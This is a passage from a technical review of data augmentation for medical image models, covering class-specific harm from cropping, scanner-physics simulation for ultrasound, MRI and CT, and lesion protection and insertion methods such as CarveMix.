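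Test-time cropping could erase a lesion. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.9 to an image with a visible tumour and 0.1 to one without, and each crop keeps three quarters of the area. For a tiny tumour in a random position, the average score over many crops is about 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A clinic with a threshold of 0.8 would then miss a patient whose whole image scored 0.9.

### Averages that hide harm to one class

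If a disease makes up 2% of the test images and the network's accuracy on it falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. A small improvement on the other classes is enough to hide the drop.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, tested cropping on ImageNet photographs. They reduced the minimum crop size from 100% of the image to 8% and averaged the results of 20 trained networks at each setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

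The damage can carry over to another task. When the researchers reused the networks to identify plants and animals and trained only a new final layer, cropping during the original training cut accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. Many hospitals start from a network trained on photographs, so their models could have a similar weakness even if the hospitals never crop images in their own training.

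Balestriero and colleagues also proved that augmentation must introduce errors if it changes the true answer and the network fits its training labels perfectly. But they found that weight decay, which discourages large weights and never alters an image, had uneven effects across classes too, so harm to a single class does not prove that the labels are wrong.

Some of the reported harm came from the labels used for testing. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored ImageNet networks with labels that allow several correct answers per photograph. For the 50 most affected classes, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping turned out to work best.

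The remaining harm often came from cropping that made two classes overlap. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars. Accuracy then falls on the wheel class, although the misleading crops came from the car class. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the augmentation for the class that caused the confusion, and accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%. Earlier attempts, which changed the augmentation for the class that lost accuracy, had failed.

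Similarly, crops that miss a tumour cause false alarms on healthy scans. But applying the same remedy by cropping only the healthy scans is risky, because the network could learn that a magnified image means "healthy", a rule that is useless for new patients.

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found that the amount of cropping that reduces accuracy differs by class. They trained networks on small pictures of clothing, cropping them by increasing amounts. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when crops removed 36% of the width and height, leaving 41% of the area. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when crops removed 10% of the width and height, and was near zero when they removed 43%. In their experiments, a transformer was less affected than the convolutional networks.

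These images are photographs, and no comparable study of medical diagnoses has varied crop strength with 20 runs per setting. The mechanism should also apply to medical images, because a large pneumonia and a small nodule, like sandals and coats, differ in how much they can be cropped and still be recognized.

### Why studies disagree

The amount of training data explains part of the disagreement, because augmentation adds less when there are more data. In the chest X-ray experiments of Seth and colleagues, rotation raised internal AUROC by 0.038 with 3,000 training images but by only 0.005 with 5,000. By this reasoning, augmentation should have helped a lot in the COVID-19 study, which had at most 474 images, so the losses there must have another cause. Training in that study was short, and some rotations reached 90 degrees, compared with 10 degrees in the pneumonia study.

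Studies can also use the same name for different operations. A "random crop" kept 77% of the image area in the ultrasound benchmark and as little as 8% in the ImageNet experiments. TrivialAugment drew from a list of operations meant for photographs in the pancreatic cyst study and from a milder list in the ultrasound benchmark.

Tuning matters because the best learning rate and training length may change with augmentation. If researchers tune these settings with augmentation and then remove it for the baseline, the baseline is at a disadvantage. In their 14-task benchmark, Tupper and Gagné tuned without augmentation and then added it, so the gains they report are probably conservative.

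The number of runs limits what a study can detect. For liver masses, the standard error of 0.012 over 30 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.066 between single runs. If a study trains one network with a transformation and one without, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.066 × √2 ≈ 0.093 even when the transformation does nothing. Measuring a true gain of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 86 runs with the transformation and 86 without. Most of the published gains for segmentation are smaller than 0.02.

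The fatty liver dataset has 550 images from only 55 patients, about 11 of whom were in the test set. All 30 networks were tested on those same patients, so the 8.7% gain from depth attenuation on that task could be specific to them, and repeated runs do not rule that out.

Methods can rank differently on internal and external tests, as mixup did on heart scans. Transformations that make a network less dependent on one scanner do little to improve its results on images from that scanner.

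### Checking a pipeline

Since published averages don't transfer reliably, developers need to check their own augmentation. Some of the work can happen before any training.

A clinician can diagnose a random sample of altered images without seeing the labels. This is more useful than asking whether the images look realistic, because unrealistic images often help training. The sample should include some unaltered scans, since clinicians also miss lesions on those. If the clinician finds no wrong labels in *n* altered images, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is about 3% for 100 images and 1% for 300.

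Where outlines of the lesions exist, a program can measure how much of each one remains after cropping, shifting or masking:

$$s = \frac{\text{lesion pixels still visible}}{\text{lesion pixels in the original image}}$$

The count should use pixels at the original scale, so that enlarging the crop doesn't inflate the result. The share of copies with *s* = 0 is the *q* in the earlier cropping calculations. Small and large lesions need separate counts. If a classification dataset has no outlines, a radiologist could outline a sample of lesions.

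Noise, blur and gamma changes leave *s* at 1 even when they hide the lesion. A contrast measure can catch these cases:

$$c = \frac{|\mu_{\text{lesion}} - \mu_{\text{surroundings}}|}{\sigma_{\text{surroundings}}}$$

Here μ is the average pixel value and σ is the standard deviation. The ratio *c* fell from 1.33 to 0.8 in the earlier example of noise added to a liver tumour. Large lesions can stay visible when *c* is low, so the clinician should look at the copies where it is lowest.

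The next step is to train with the full recipe and then remove one transformation at a time, using several random seeds for each version. In the ultrasound benchmark, removing noise from the pool of 14 raised the Dice score for liver masses from 0.389 to 0.453. Removal can miss the effects of redundant transformations, because if zoom and cropping have similar effects, removing either one changes little. Tupper and Gagné recommend training with each transformation alone, which helps with that problem but misses the effects of combinations, such as mixup with nnU-Net's usual augmentation.

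Augmentation strength should be tested separately. Angelakis and Rass propose a way to do this with fewer networks, called robustness scouting. They train a few networks at widely spaced strengths, plot the accuracy of each class, and add finer steps only where a class's accuracy begins to fall. This took 112 networks instead of 1,860. A single summary measure can hide a fall in one class. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) compares the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes with and without augmentation. If three classes go from 95%, 80% and 60% to 96%, 62% and 61%, the gap stays at 35 points even though the middle class loses 18.

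Studies should report results for every class and every range of lesion size, on both internal and external patients. In the OCT study, a change of network design barely changed the overall Dice score for degeneration, but raised it from 0.47 to 0.50 for lesions under 500 pixels. An augmentation could lower the score for small lesions with just as little effect on the overall score. Studies should also count missed lesions and false alarms separately, because erased and fabricated lesions push the errors in different directions.

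Each figure should be reported with the number of patients it is based on. If a network finds 16 of 20 cancers of a rare type, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%. With so few cases, a developer cannot tell whether a transformation has worsened the network's performance on that class, so the checks made before training are the better guide.

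## Imitating how scanners vary

The same patient can look quite different on two machines. Acquisition simulation restricts augmentation to differences of this kind. It alters a scan only as another machine, another setting or a movement of the patient would. If *a* stands for the patient's anatomy, including any disease, and *s* for the scanner and its settings, the image is

$$x = g(a, s)$$

where *g* is the imaging process. The simulation replaces *s* with other settings and leaves *a* alone, so a label that describes the patient, such as "has a liver tumour", stays true. The new settings can still make the tumour invisible, and then a true label no longer fits the picture.

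### Depth and shadow in ultrasound

An ultrasound probe sends sound into the body and builds an image from the echoes. Tissue absorbs and scatters the sound, so echoes from deeper tissue are weaker. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* imitates this by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by

$$A = (1-\lambda)\,e^{-\mu d} + \lambda$$

Here *d* is the distance from the probe as a fraction of the image size, with the probe at the middle of the top edge. The rate μ sets how quickly brightness falls, and λ is the share of brightness that remains no matter how deep the tissue is. By default, λ is 0 and the program draws μ uniformly at random between 0 and 3.

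With λ = 0 and μ = 1.5, tissue at depth 0.8 keeps e^(−1.2), or 30%, of its brightness. Half of all draws darken it more than this, and the strongest leave it with 9% of its original brightness.

Suppose a faint lesion at that depth has a grey level of 46, on a scale of 0 to 255, and the tissue around it has 40. Attenuation lowers them to 13.9 and 12.0, which shrinks the difference from 6 levels to 1.8. As with a gamma change, this loses no information as long as the program keeps decimal values. Rounding gives 14 and 12, which still differ. But a lesion that started at 41, one level brighter than its surroundings, also rounds to 12 and vanishes.

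Adding noise does more damage. If the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels after the attenuation, the first lesion's contrast-to-noise ratio is 0.36, compared with 1.2 if the same noise were added to the original image. Adding the noise after the attenuation is closer to reality, because the electronic noise in a machine's receiver does not weaken with tissue depth.

The formula is only a rough imitation in other ways too. Most machines display the logarithm of the echo strength, so real attenuation subtracts from the grey level instead of multiplying it. With subtraction, the lesion would stay about 6 levels brighter than its surroundings until both approached black. Machines also amplify late echoes to compensate for depth.

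A second simulation imitates acoustic shadows, the dark areas behind air, bone or stones that block the sound. Smistad and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for *Highlighting nerves and blood vessels for ultrasound guided axillary nerve block procedures*, which used scans of 49 people. The program multiplies the image by

$$G = 1 - s\,e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad r^2 = \left(\frac{x-x_0}{\sigma_x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y-y_0}{\sigma_y}\right)^2$$

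Here *r* is the distance from the shadow's centre, (*x*₀, *y*₀), in units of the shadow's width. The centre is random, the widths σₓ and σᵧ range from 0.1 to 0.4 of the image size, and the strength *s* ranges from 0.25 to 0.8 in the version for fan-shaped scans. At *s* = 0.8, the centre keeps 20% of its brightness and a point one width to the side keeps 51%.

This produces a soft oval that can appear anywhere, whereas a real shadow runs from the blocking object to the bottom of the image. But adding more realistic shadows to healthy scans could fabricate a sign of disease, because gallstones typically cast a clean dark shadow that helps doctors recognise them.

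A third simulation adds a band of static at a random distance from the probe, with values up to half the brightness range, enough to hide the faint lesion. Developers can limit the damage by using these effects sparingly. *Enhanced Deep Neural Network for Prostate Segmentation in Micro-Ultrasound Images* applied the three simulations and a speckle-smoothing filter with a probability of 0.2, which gave the best result in its tests.

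### Uneven brightness and movement in MRI

The coil that receives the signal in an MRI scanner is more sensitive to nearby tissue, so brightness drifts smoothly across the image. This drift is called the bias field. A program can imitate it by multiplying the image by

$$b(x,y) = \exp\left(c_1 x + c_2 y + c_3 x^2 + c_4 xy + c_5 y^2\right)$$

with small random coefficients. Suppose the field rises from 0.8 on one side of a head to 1.2 on the other, 200 mm away. The same tissue then appears 50% brighter on the second side. Across a 10 mm lesion, though, the field changes by only 0.02, so the lesion keeps nearly all of its contrast with its immediate surroundings. The greater risk is to diffuse disease that brightens or darkens a large region gradually, because a bias field can cancel or imitate such a change.

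*Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) combines random bias fields, gamma changes between 1 and 1.65, and a further random change of intensities, then blends the result with the original in a random proportion. This is meant to cover scanner variation while preserving anatomy. The random intensity step blurs the image, so the program enlarges each scan beforehand and shrinks it afterwards to keep it sharp.

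Simulating movement requires a detour through the data that the scanner records. An MRI scanner measures the strengths of wave patterns of different frequencies, line by line, in a grid called k-space. A Fourier transform then turns this grid into a picture. If the patient moves during the scan, some lines describe one position and the rest describe another. A program can reproduce this from a finished image:

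1. Shift or rotate the image to make a copy in the second position.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to both versions.
3. Build a new grid, taking some lines from the first version and the rest from the second.
4. Transform the mixed grid back into a picture.

The case in which every second line comes from a copy shifted by δ rows can be worked out exactly. For an image with *N* rows that wraps around at the edges, row *y* becomes

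$$x'(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[x(y) + x(y-\delta)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[x(y+\tfrac{N}{2}) - x(y-\delta+\tfrac{N}{2})\big]$$

The simulated movement splits a lesion that is one row high and 100 units brighter than its surroundings into two lesions, δ rows apart and each only 50 units brighter. It also creates two false spots, or ghosts, half an image away, one 50 units too bright and the other 50 units too dark. Real patients seldom alternate so regularly between two positions, and irregular movement produces fainter, more spread-out ghosts.

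### Dose and sharpness in CT

A CT scanner counts X-ray photons, and the counts fluctuate at random. If a detector expects *N* photons, the standard deviation is √*N*, so the fluctuation relative to the signal is 1/√*N*. Reducing the dose to a fraction *f* therefore multiplies the noise by 1/√*f*. To imitate the lower dose on a scan whose noise is σ, a program adds independent noise with a standard deviation of

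$$\sigma_{\text{add}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{f} - 1}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example of a tumour 20 HU darker than the liver on a scan with 15 HU of noise.

| Dose | Noise to add | Total noise | Contrast-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 HU | 15 HU | 1.33 |
| 25% | 26 HU | 30 HU | 0.67 |
| 10% | 45 HU | 47 HU | 0.42 |
| 5% | 65 HU | 67 HU | 0.30 |

More exact simulations add the noise to the scanner's raw data, before the software reconstructs the image. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* used this approach to simulate 10% and 25% of the original dose for 100 lung screening scans. It then reconstructed the data at all three doses with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel (the filter that sets the balance between fine detail and noise), making nine versions of every scan. *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on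 low‐dose CT* used low-dose scans from a method that also accounts for electronic noise, automatic exposure control and the filter that shapes the X-ray beam.

Most public datasets contain only finished images. In those, noise has a grain that depends on the kernel, which ordinary pixel-by-pixel noise lacks. Farhangi and Mostofa, in *Physics-Informed Data Augmentation (PIDA) to simulate low dose CT scans*, recreate the grain from the noise power spectrum (NPS), which records how much of the noise occurs at each spatial frequency:

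$$n = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left\{\sqrt{\text{NPS}(u,v)}\; e^{i\varphi(u,v)}\right\}$$

The square root gives each frequency its proper strength, the random phases φ make every sample different, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the result into a noise image. The grain of the noise matters for small nodules because a clump as wide as a nodule can hide or mimic one, while isolated noisy pixels rarely do.

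Sharpness affects measurement more than detection. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) reports how a detection model measured 155 nodules on pairs of images that differed only in whether they were reconstructed with a soft or a sharp kernel. The measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, and 8 nodules (5.2%) crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm threshold that determines follow-up. The model's confidence that a nodule was present did not change significantly. Simulated dose reduction lowered that confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change the measurements.

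Changing the kernel therefore preserves a label based on the nodule's true size, but may not preserve one based on a measurement. Developers cannot always tell from the file header which kernels their dataset contains, because reconstructions with different textures can carry the same kernel name. Soliman used four simple measures of noise and texture to tell real reconstructions apart, with an AUROC of about 0.95.

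In the same study, the simulated kernel shifted diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real kernel change did, but it changed a measure of fine texture only about one-eighth as much. Adjusting the simulation's strength could not have corrected both errors at once.

### Dyes on tissue slides

Slides differ in shape as well as in stain and scanner. Cossio (2023) notes in *Augmenting Medical Imaging* that tissue can stretch when a technician cuts and mounts it. A program can imitate this stretching with shear.

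To vary the stain realistically, the program first estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains. Dyes absorb light multiplicatively, so their effects add up on a logarithmic scale. For each colour channel *c*, with *I* the light that passes through the tissue and *I*₀ the light that passes through clear glass,

$$-\log_{10}\frac{I_c}{I_0} = S_{cH}\,h + S_{cE}\,e$$

Here *h* and *e* are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin, and the *S* values measure how strongly each dye absorbs each colour. Red, green and blue give three equations for two unknowns, so the program finds the *h* and *e* that fit best. It then multiplies *h* and *e* by separate random factors and uses the equation to calculate the new colours.

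Suppose a nucleus contains only hematoxylin and lets through 25% of the red light. With 20% more dye, it lets through 0.25^1.2, or about 19%, while clear glass still lets through 100%. For a single dye, this is the same calculation as a gamma change with γ = 1.2. Separating the stains gives each dye its own exponent and keeps the result within the colours that the two dyes can produce, whereas a large hue shift could turn the nuclei green.

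### When a real scan would hide the lesion too

Even realistic augmentation can make disease harder to see. HealthDay's *Sensitivity Reduced on Low-Dose Pediatric CT Scans for Small Lung Nodules* (2024) describes a study by Hardie and colleagues of 73 young patients who had a standard-dose and a low-dose chest CT during the same visit. Two detection programs trained on adults found a smaller share of the small nodules on the low-dose scans. A radiologist might still have seen some of the nodules the programs missed, but a perfect simulation of the lower dose would have made the same nodules harder to find.

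Keeping the label "diseased" on such a copy can be right if hidden lesions are as common in training as in the clinic. Suppose half the patients have a tumour, and 5% of the tumours are invisible on real scans because of shadows, noise or movement. By the earlier formula, *q*/(1 + *q*), a normal-looking scan then has a 4.8% chance of belonging to a patient with a tumour, so 4.8% is the correct score for that scan.

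If augmentation raises the hidden share to 20%, the score rises to 17%, even though each altered scan might be realistic. A developer therefore needs to match both the frequency and the severity of real faults. If a clinic always submits whole scans, however, crops that remove the lesion are unrealistic at any frequency.

### MedMNIST-C

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built *MedMNIST-C*, a collection of simulated faults for 12 public datasets covering nine kinds of image. They chose faults to suit each dataset, included compression artefacts and coarse pixels for all of them, and gave every fault five levels of severity.

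| Images | Some of the simulated faults |
|---|---|
| Tissue slides and blood cells | stain deposits, air bubbles, poor focus, changed saturation |
| Chest X-rays and abdominal CT | noise, blur, changed brightness, contrast and gamma |
| Skin lesions | black corners from the instrument, printed characters, poor focus |
| Retinal OCT | speckle, motion blur, low contrast |
| Breast ultrasound | speckle, motion blur, changed brightness, low contrast |

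The collection's first use is to test models trained on clean images. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over all the datasets.

| Network | Clean images | Images with faults |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% |

VGG16 did best on clean images, but the vision transformer ViT-B/16 lost only 7 points when the faults were added, while the others lost 15 to 20. Because the benchmark keeps each image's original label at every severity, a wrong answer on a badly degraded scan may mean either that the network is fragile or that the fault has hidden the disease.

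The second use is augmentation. For each training image, the program either makes no change or picks one fault from the dataset's list and draws a strength between the mildest and most severe levels. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way and tested it on the images with faults. Without augmentation, the average AUROC was 0.841.

| Augmentation | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| CutMix | +0.010 |
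| Mixup | +0.027 |
| RandAugment, one operation at a time | +0.039 |
| Simulated faults, tested on a category left out of training | +0.040 |
| Simulated faults, all categories | +0.092 |

The large gain in the last row came from training the network on the same kinds of fault that it was tested on. For the row above, the researchers divided the faults into categories such as noise, blur and colour, and tested each category on networks that had trained only on the others. This cut the gain by more than half, leaving it practically the same as RandAugment's. RandAugment did better on six datasets, worse on five and the same on one.

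This result is useful to a hospital that knows which faults to expect, since training on them works well. It is little evidence that training on realistic faults also prepares a network for unfamiliar ones. The two methods also overlap, because many of the simulated faults are ordinary changes of brightness, contrast and blur. Those for breast ultrasound include neither shadows nor depth attenuation. Simulating each machine's physics more closely might show a clearer difference between the methods.

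### Tests on low-dose and outside scans

Simulating scanner variation helps most clearly when a network is tested on the same condition that was simulated in training. Bloom, Mathai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes*, trained one nnU-Net on 90 full-dose CT scans and another on the same scans plus simulated versions at 75% to 5% of the dose. On 61 other patients, the network trained with simulated scans did significantly better at 10% and 5% of the dose. Even so, its sensitivity fell from 84.6% at full dose to 73.8% at 5%, and its Dice score fell from 0.83 to 0.75.

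The reduced-dose test scans were simulated too, so any error in the simulation would have been present in both training and testing. The network trained with simulated doses had a Dice score of 0.76 on 120 scans from a separate dataset. That score alone does not show how much the simulation contributed.

In an earlier comparison that also favoured simulation, *A novel physics-based data augmentation approach for improved robust deep learning* (Wahi-Anwar, Emaminejad and colleagues, 2021) reported that physics-based augmentation was better than geometric augmentation at removing false alarms from nodule detection on low-dose CT. But noise and rotation prepare a network for different kinds of variation. It would have been fairer to compare physics-based augmentation with generic noise of the same strength, as Farhangi and Mostofa set up their code to do.

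*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an augmentation method that aims to stop networks from relying on appearance specific to one scanner. The method reached Dice scores of 0.863 for abdominal organs on MRI and CT, 0.850 for hearts scanned at several centres and 0.704 for prostates from several sources. The review reports that it outperformed traditional augmentation, especially when new scans differed greatly from the training scans. These results support targeting scanner differences, though a method can do this without imitating the physics of any real machine.

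Some studies of acquisition simulation cannot show whether it helps a classifier work at other hospitals, because they test only on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. In *StoneXAI-Net*, Karthick and Chowdhary (2026) simulated photon noise, changes in the display window and beam hardening, an artefact that arises because tissue absorbs low-energy X-rays first. Their classifier recognised kidney stones on CT with 97.4% accuracy in cross-validation on images from the same three hospitals. They cite an earlier classifier that reached about 99.6% on the same dataset.

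### How realistic a simulation needs to be

A network might not need realistic training images to cope with new scanners. According to *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025), augmentation improves generalisation by exposing a model to more variability than the training set contains. The review's examples include swapping patches of an image and filtering it with random kernels, neither of which imitates a scanner. Domain randomisation takes this idea furthest. If the training images vary more widely than scans from real machines do, a new machine's scans should fall within the range the network can already handle.

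Vaish and colleagues also argue that developers often cannot anticipate every fault. Mixup makes blends that no scanner would produce, yet it helped their networks on scans from other hospitals. The wave patterns they added are weaker evidence against realism than they seem. Each wave amounts to a change at one point in the frequency data, and a burst of radio interference in an MRI scanner does much the same. Their test included this fault, so the supposedly unrealistic method in effect simulated it.

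The ultrasound benchmark supports the same conclusion, because none of its specialised transformations consistently beat all the generic ones. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* therefore advises researchers to try standard transformations before developing their own.

The best argument for imitating scanners is that experts can check whether the labels still hold, more than any gain in accuracy. A radiologist has little basis for judging a brightness multiplied by 1.9, because no scanner setting corresponds to it. If the simulated change is a dose reduced to 10%, a physicist can check whether any local protocol goes that low, and a radiologist can look at such scans and mark which lesions are still visible. Elhamiasl and Nuyts, in *Low-dose X-ray CT simulation from an available higher-dose scan*, developed their simulator mainly to find the lowest dose that still provides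 enough clinical information. Augmentation could use the same limit. Vaish and colleagues similarly relied on experienced MRI technicians when they set the severity of their simulated faults.

Both arguments can be right, since they apply to different tasks. When a network has to outline a heart or a prostate, the organ stays recognizable under almost any change of texture or brightness, so wide, unrealistic variation carries little risk. When the label depends on a faint lesion, a limit that someone can check is more useful. In the ultrasound example, if sonographers would repeat any scan where tissue at depth 0.8 had lost more than 70% of its brightness, the developer should cap μ at 1.5, half of the default maximum.

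## Protecting, moving and inserting lesions

Weakening an alteration protects faint lesions, but it also reduces the variety that augmentation adds. A developer who knows where the lesion is can instead use lesion-aware augmentation, which either alters the rest of the scan strongly and leaves the lesion unchanged, or cuts the lesion out and pastes it into another scan.

### Leaving the lesion unaltered

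With crops and masks, the program can discard any draw that removes the lesion. With noise, blur or a gamma change, it can alter the whole scan and then put the original pixels back:

$$x' = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot t(x)$$

Here *M* is 1 inside the protected region and 0 elsewhere.

Restoring a lesion's original pixels after augmentation goes wrong if the augmentation moves pixels. For example, a 10-degree rotation moves a lesion about 17 pixels if it is 100 pixels from the centre. If the lesion is 10 pixels wide and its original pixels are restored in their old place, the augmented copy has two lesions.

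Protecting a lesion can cause problems even when the augmentation doesn't move anything. The lesion always keeps the brightness and sharpness of the original scan, so training doesn't prepare the network for lesions that look different on another scanner. A sharp lesion in a blurred scan also has a visible border. If only diseased scans have a protected region, the network can learn to recognise the border instead of the disease. Protecting random regions of healthy scans as well would remove this clue.

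In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Anatomy-aware data augmentation techniques in contrastive self-supervised learning for diagnosing hip osteoarthritis*, Yancheva (2025) tested protection on 6,859 hip X-rays from a study of 1,002 people. Osteoarthritis wears away cartilage, which X-rays do not show, so the main early sign is a narrower gap between the bones. Yancheva placed a box around this gap using software that outlines the bones. Both healthy and diseased hips get a box, so its border does not reveal the diagnosis.

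Yancheva pretrained four networks with SimCLR. All four used blur, contrast changes, crops that kept 30% to 90% of the image, and erased rectangles covering 5% to 15% of it. The networks differed only in which of these alterations had to leave the box intact.

| Alterations that spared the joint | AUROC | p-value against none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | – |
| Blur and contrast | 0.69 | 0.36 |
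| Crops and erasing | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Protecting the joint from every alteration gave no gain, but protecting it only from crops and erasing looked promising. This is plausible because a crop can remove the gap in the joint entirely, while mild blur cannot. However, Yancheva trained each version only once, and a p-value of 0.04 is not significant after correction for three comparisons. The significance test also assumes the X-rays are independent, although many show the same person at different visits.

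Another odd result is that the gain vanished when all four alterations left the joint unchanged. Yancheva suggests that this makes the two views too similar for SimCLR to learn much from them, and notes that restoring the box after blur or contrast changes leaves hard lines around it.

### Regions that a model depends on

When no outline exists, a trained model can be used to choose which regions to protect. This is commonly done with a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Keep the Core* that these maps show at best which regions a model attends to, not which ones its decision depends on. The researchers instead measure a region's importance by how easily a small change to it spoils the output.

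Their first algorithm, SAGE, starts from a trained segmentation network *f* with fixed weights. It divides the scan into squares and gives each one a gate *m* between 0 and 1 and a small change δ in pixel values. The altered scan is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + m \odot \delta$$

and SAGE adjusts *m* and δ to minimise

$$-L_{\text{seg}}\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \mu\|m\|_1 + \beta\|\delta\|_1$$

The first term falls as the segmentation gets worse. The second rises with every open gate, and the third rises with the size of the changes. Gates therefore stay open only where a small change worsens the segmentation most, and their final values form the importance map.

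The second algorithm, KEEP, uses the map when it trains a new network:

1. Apply an ordinary alteration to the whole scan.
2. Restore the original pixels in the squares with the highest scores.
3. Optionally, blank out some of the squares with low scores.

The researchers tested this by having networks outline grey matter, white matter and fluid in brain MRI. In their main comparisons on OASIS-1, a dataset of 421 people, protection changed Dice by less than one point. The effect was larger on MRBrainS13, which has scans of only 20 people. The table shows Dice on that dataset for one type of network, averaged over the three tissues. Without any of these alterations, the network scored 0.696.

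| Alteration | Unprotected | Map from the same type of network | Map from another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Erasing | 0.696 | 0.718 | 0.695 |
| Cutout | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.709 |
| Mixup | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.710 |
| CutMix | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.708 |

Zhang, Jia and colleagues call the improvement with another network's maps stable, but they found no improvement with Random Erasing. They also report no measure of variation for the scores. The bigger limitation is that the experiment does not test the paper's main concern, the loss of small lesions, because these tissues fill most of the brain.

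Their objection to saliency maps applies to SAGE too. It finds what a network depends on, which need not be what matters clinically. If the network relies on a scanner artefact, SAGE will mark it as important. If the network misses a faint lesion, a small change there can hardly make the output worse, so the lesion gets a low score and KEEP may blank it out. A radiologist's outline avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the network.

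### How to move a lesion

Pasting lesions into other scans predates most methods in use today. Pezeshk, Sahiner and colleagues (2015), in *Improving CAD performance by seamless insertion of pulmonary nodules in chest CT*, copied lung nodules to new places and added the results to the training data of a detection system. In several tests on natural nodules, the system did significantly better than one trained only on the original scans. Pezeshk, Petrick and Sahiner (2016), in *Seamless lesion insertion in digital mammography*, did the same with breast masses and microcalcifications, and radiologists could not reliably tell the inserted lesions from real ones.

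A widely used recent method is *CarveMix*, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CarveMix*, designed for outlining brain lesions. It begins by computing how far each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) lies from the lesion's edge, counting distances inside the lesion as negative. It then cuts out every voxel whose distance is at most λ. If the deepest point of the lesion is *R* from the edge, the program draws λ from

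$$\lambda \sim \tfrac{1}{2}\,U\!\left(-\tfrac{R}{2},\, 0\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,U(0,\, R)$$

where *U* is a uniform distribution. For a ball-shaped lesion with a radius of 10 mm, the piece has a radius between 5 and 20 mm. A large piece includes some of the donor's healthy tissue, and a small one leaves out the lesion's rim.

The next step is to choose where to put the lesion. CarveMix pastes the piece at the same coordinates in the second scan. This is reasonable if all the brains are aligned, but it never produces a lesion in a new location. *LesionMix* (2023) instead samples positions from a map of where lesions tend to occur. *LobePrior segments lung lobes on computed tomography images* aligns severe lung lesions from 20 CT scans to a template, so that they land inside the second patient's lungs.

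The site for an inserted lesion is easiest to choose when the anatomy defines the disease. An endoleak, for example, is blood that leaks into an aneurysm after a surgeon has lined the artery with a stent. *Machine learning for endoleak detection after endovascular aortic repair* describes a program that draws randomly shaped leaks inside the outline of the aneurysm and can also remove real ones. A radiologist checked the results before training.

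The program then has to fit the piece to its new surroundings, because pasting it unchanged can reverse a lesion's appearance. For example, a multiple sclerosis lesion with a brightness of 120 looks bright in a spinal cord of 100 but dark in a second patient's cord of 140. Walsh, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *LesionSCynth*, found such reversals in their spinal cord scans even after rescaling every scan to the same mean and standard deviation.

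Poisson blending avoids this by copying the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixel values. *Self-supervised brain lesion generation for effective data augmentation of medical images* explains that these differences, the gradient, come from the source image and the overall intensity comes from the target. In one dimension, a lesion with the values 100, 130, 130, 100 becomes 80, 110, 110, 80 in tissue with a brightness of 80. The copied piece must include a margin of healthy tissue. If the cut runs through the lesion, so that the values are 130, 130, 130, 130, there are no differences to copy, and the lesion disappears because every pixel becomes 80.

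A simpler option is to fade the piece in at its edge. Teo and Punithakumar (2026), in *Native-Space 3D CarveMix for Multi-Site T1w Stroke Segmentation*, mix the two scans with the weight

$$\alpha = \min(d/3,\ 1)$$

where *d* is the distance in voxels to the nearest point outside the lesion. Voxels at the rim take a third of their value from the donor. A cube-shaped lesion three voxels wide has 26 rim voxels and one at the centre with a weight of two thirds. If healthy tissue is equally bright in both patients, the lesion keeps only 35% of its contrast on average. The edge looks smooth, but a faint small lesion can vanish.

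Finally, the program updates the mask. CarveMix combines the two masks as CutMix combines images, except that the pasted region follows the lesion:

$$Y = M \odot Y_i + (1-M) \odot Y_j$$

Here *M* is 1 inside the piece, $Y_i$ is the donor's mask and $Y_j$ is the second patient's.

Teo and Punithakumar mark every voxel that belonged to a lesion in either scan, so their mask covers the whole pasted lesion, including the parts that blending has faded. For classification, the program would change a healthy scan's label to "diseased", which is correct only if the pasted lesion is still visible.

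### Tests on strokes and spinal cords

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested CarveMix on two sets of stroke MRI scans, one of old strokes (ATLAS) and one of recent strokes, with 50 test scans from each. All versions also used nnU-Net's usual augmentation. The table shows Dice scores.

| Training scans | Usual only | Mixup | CutMix | CarveMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old strokes, 170 | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.561 | 0.639 |
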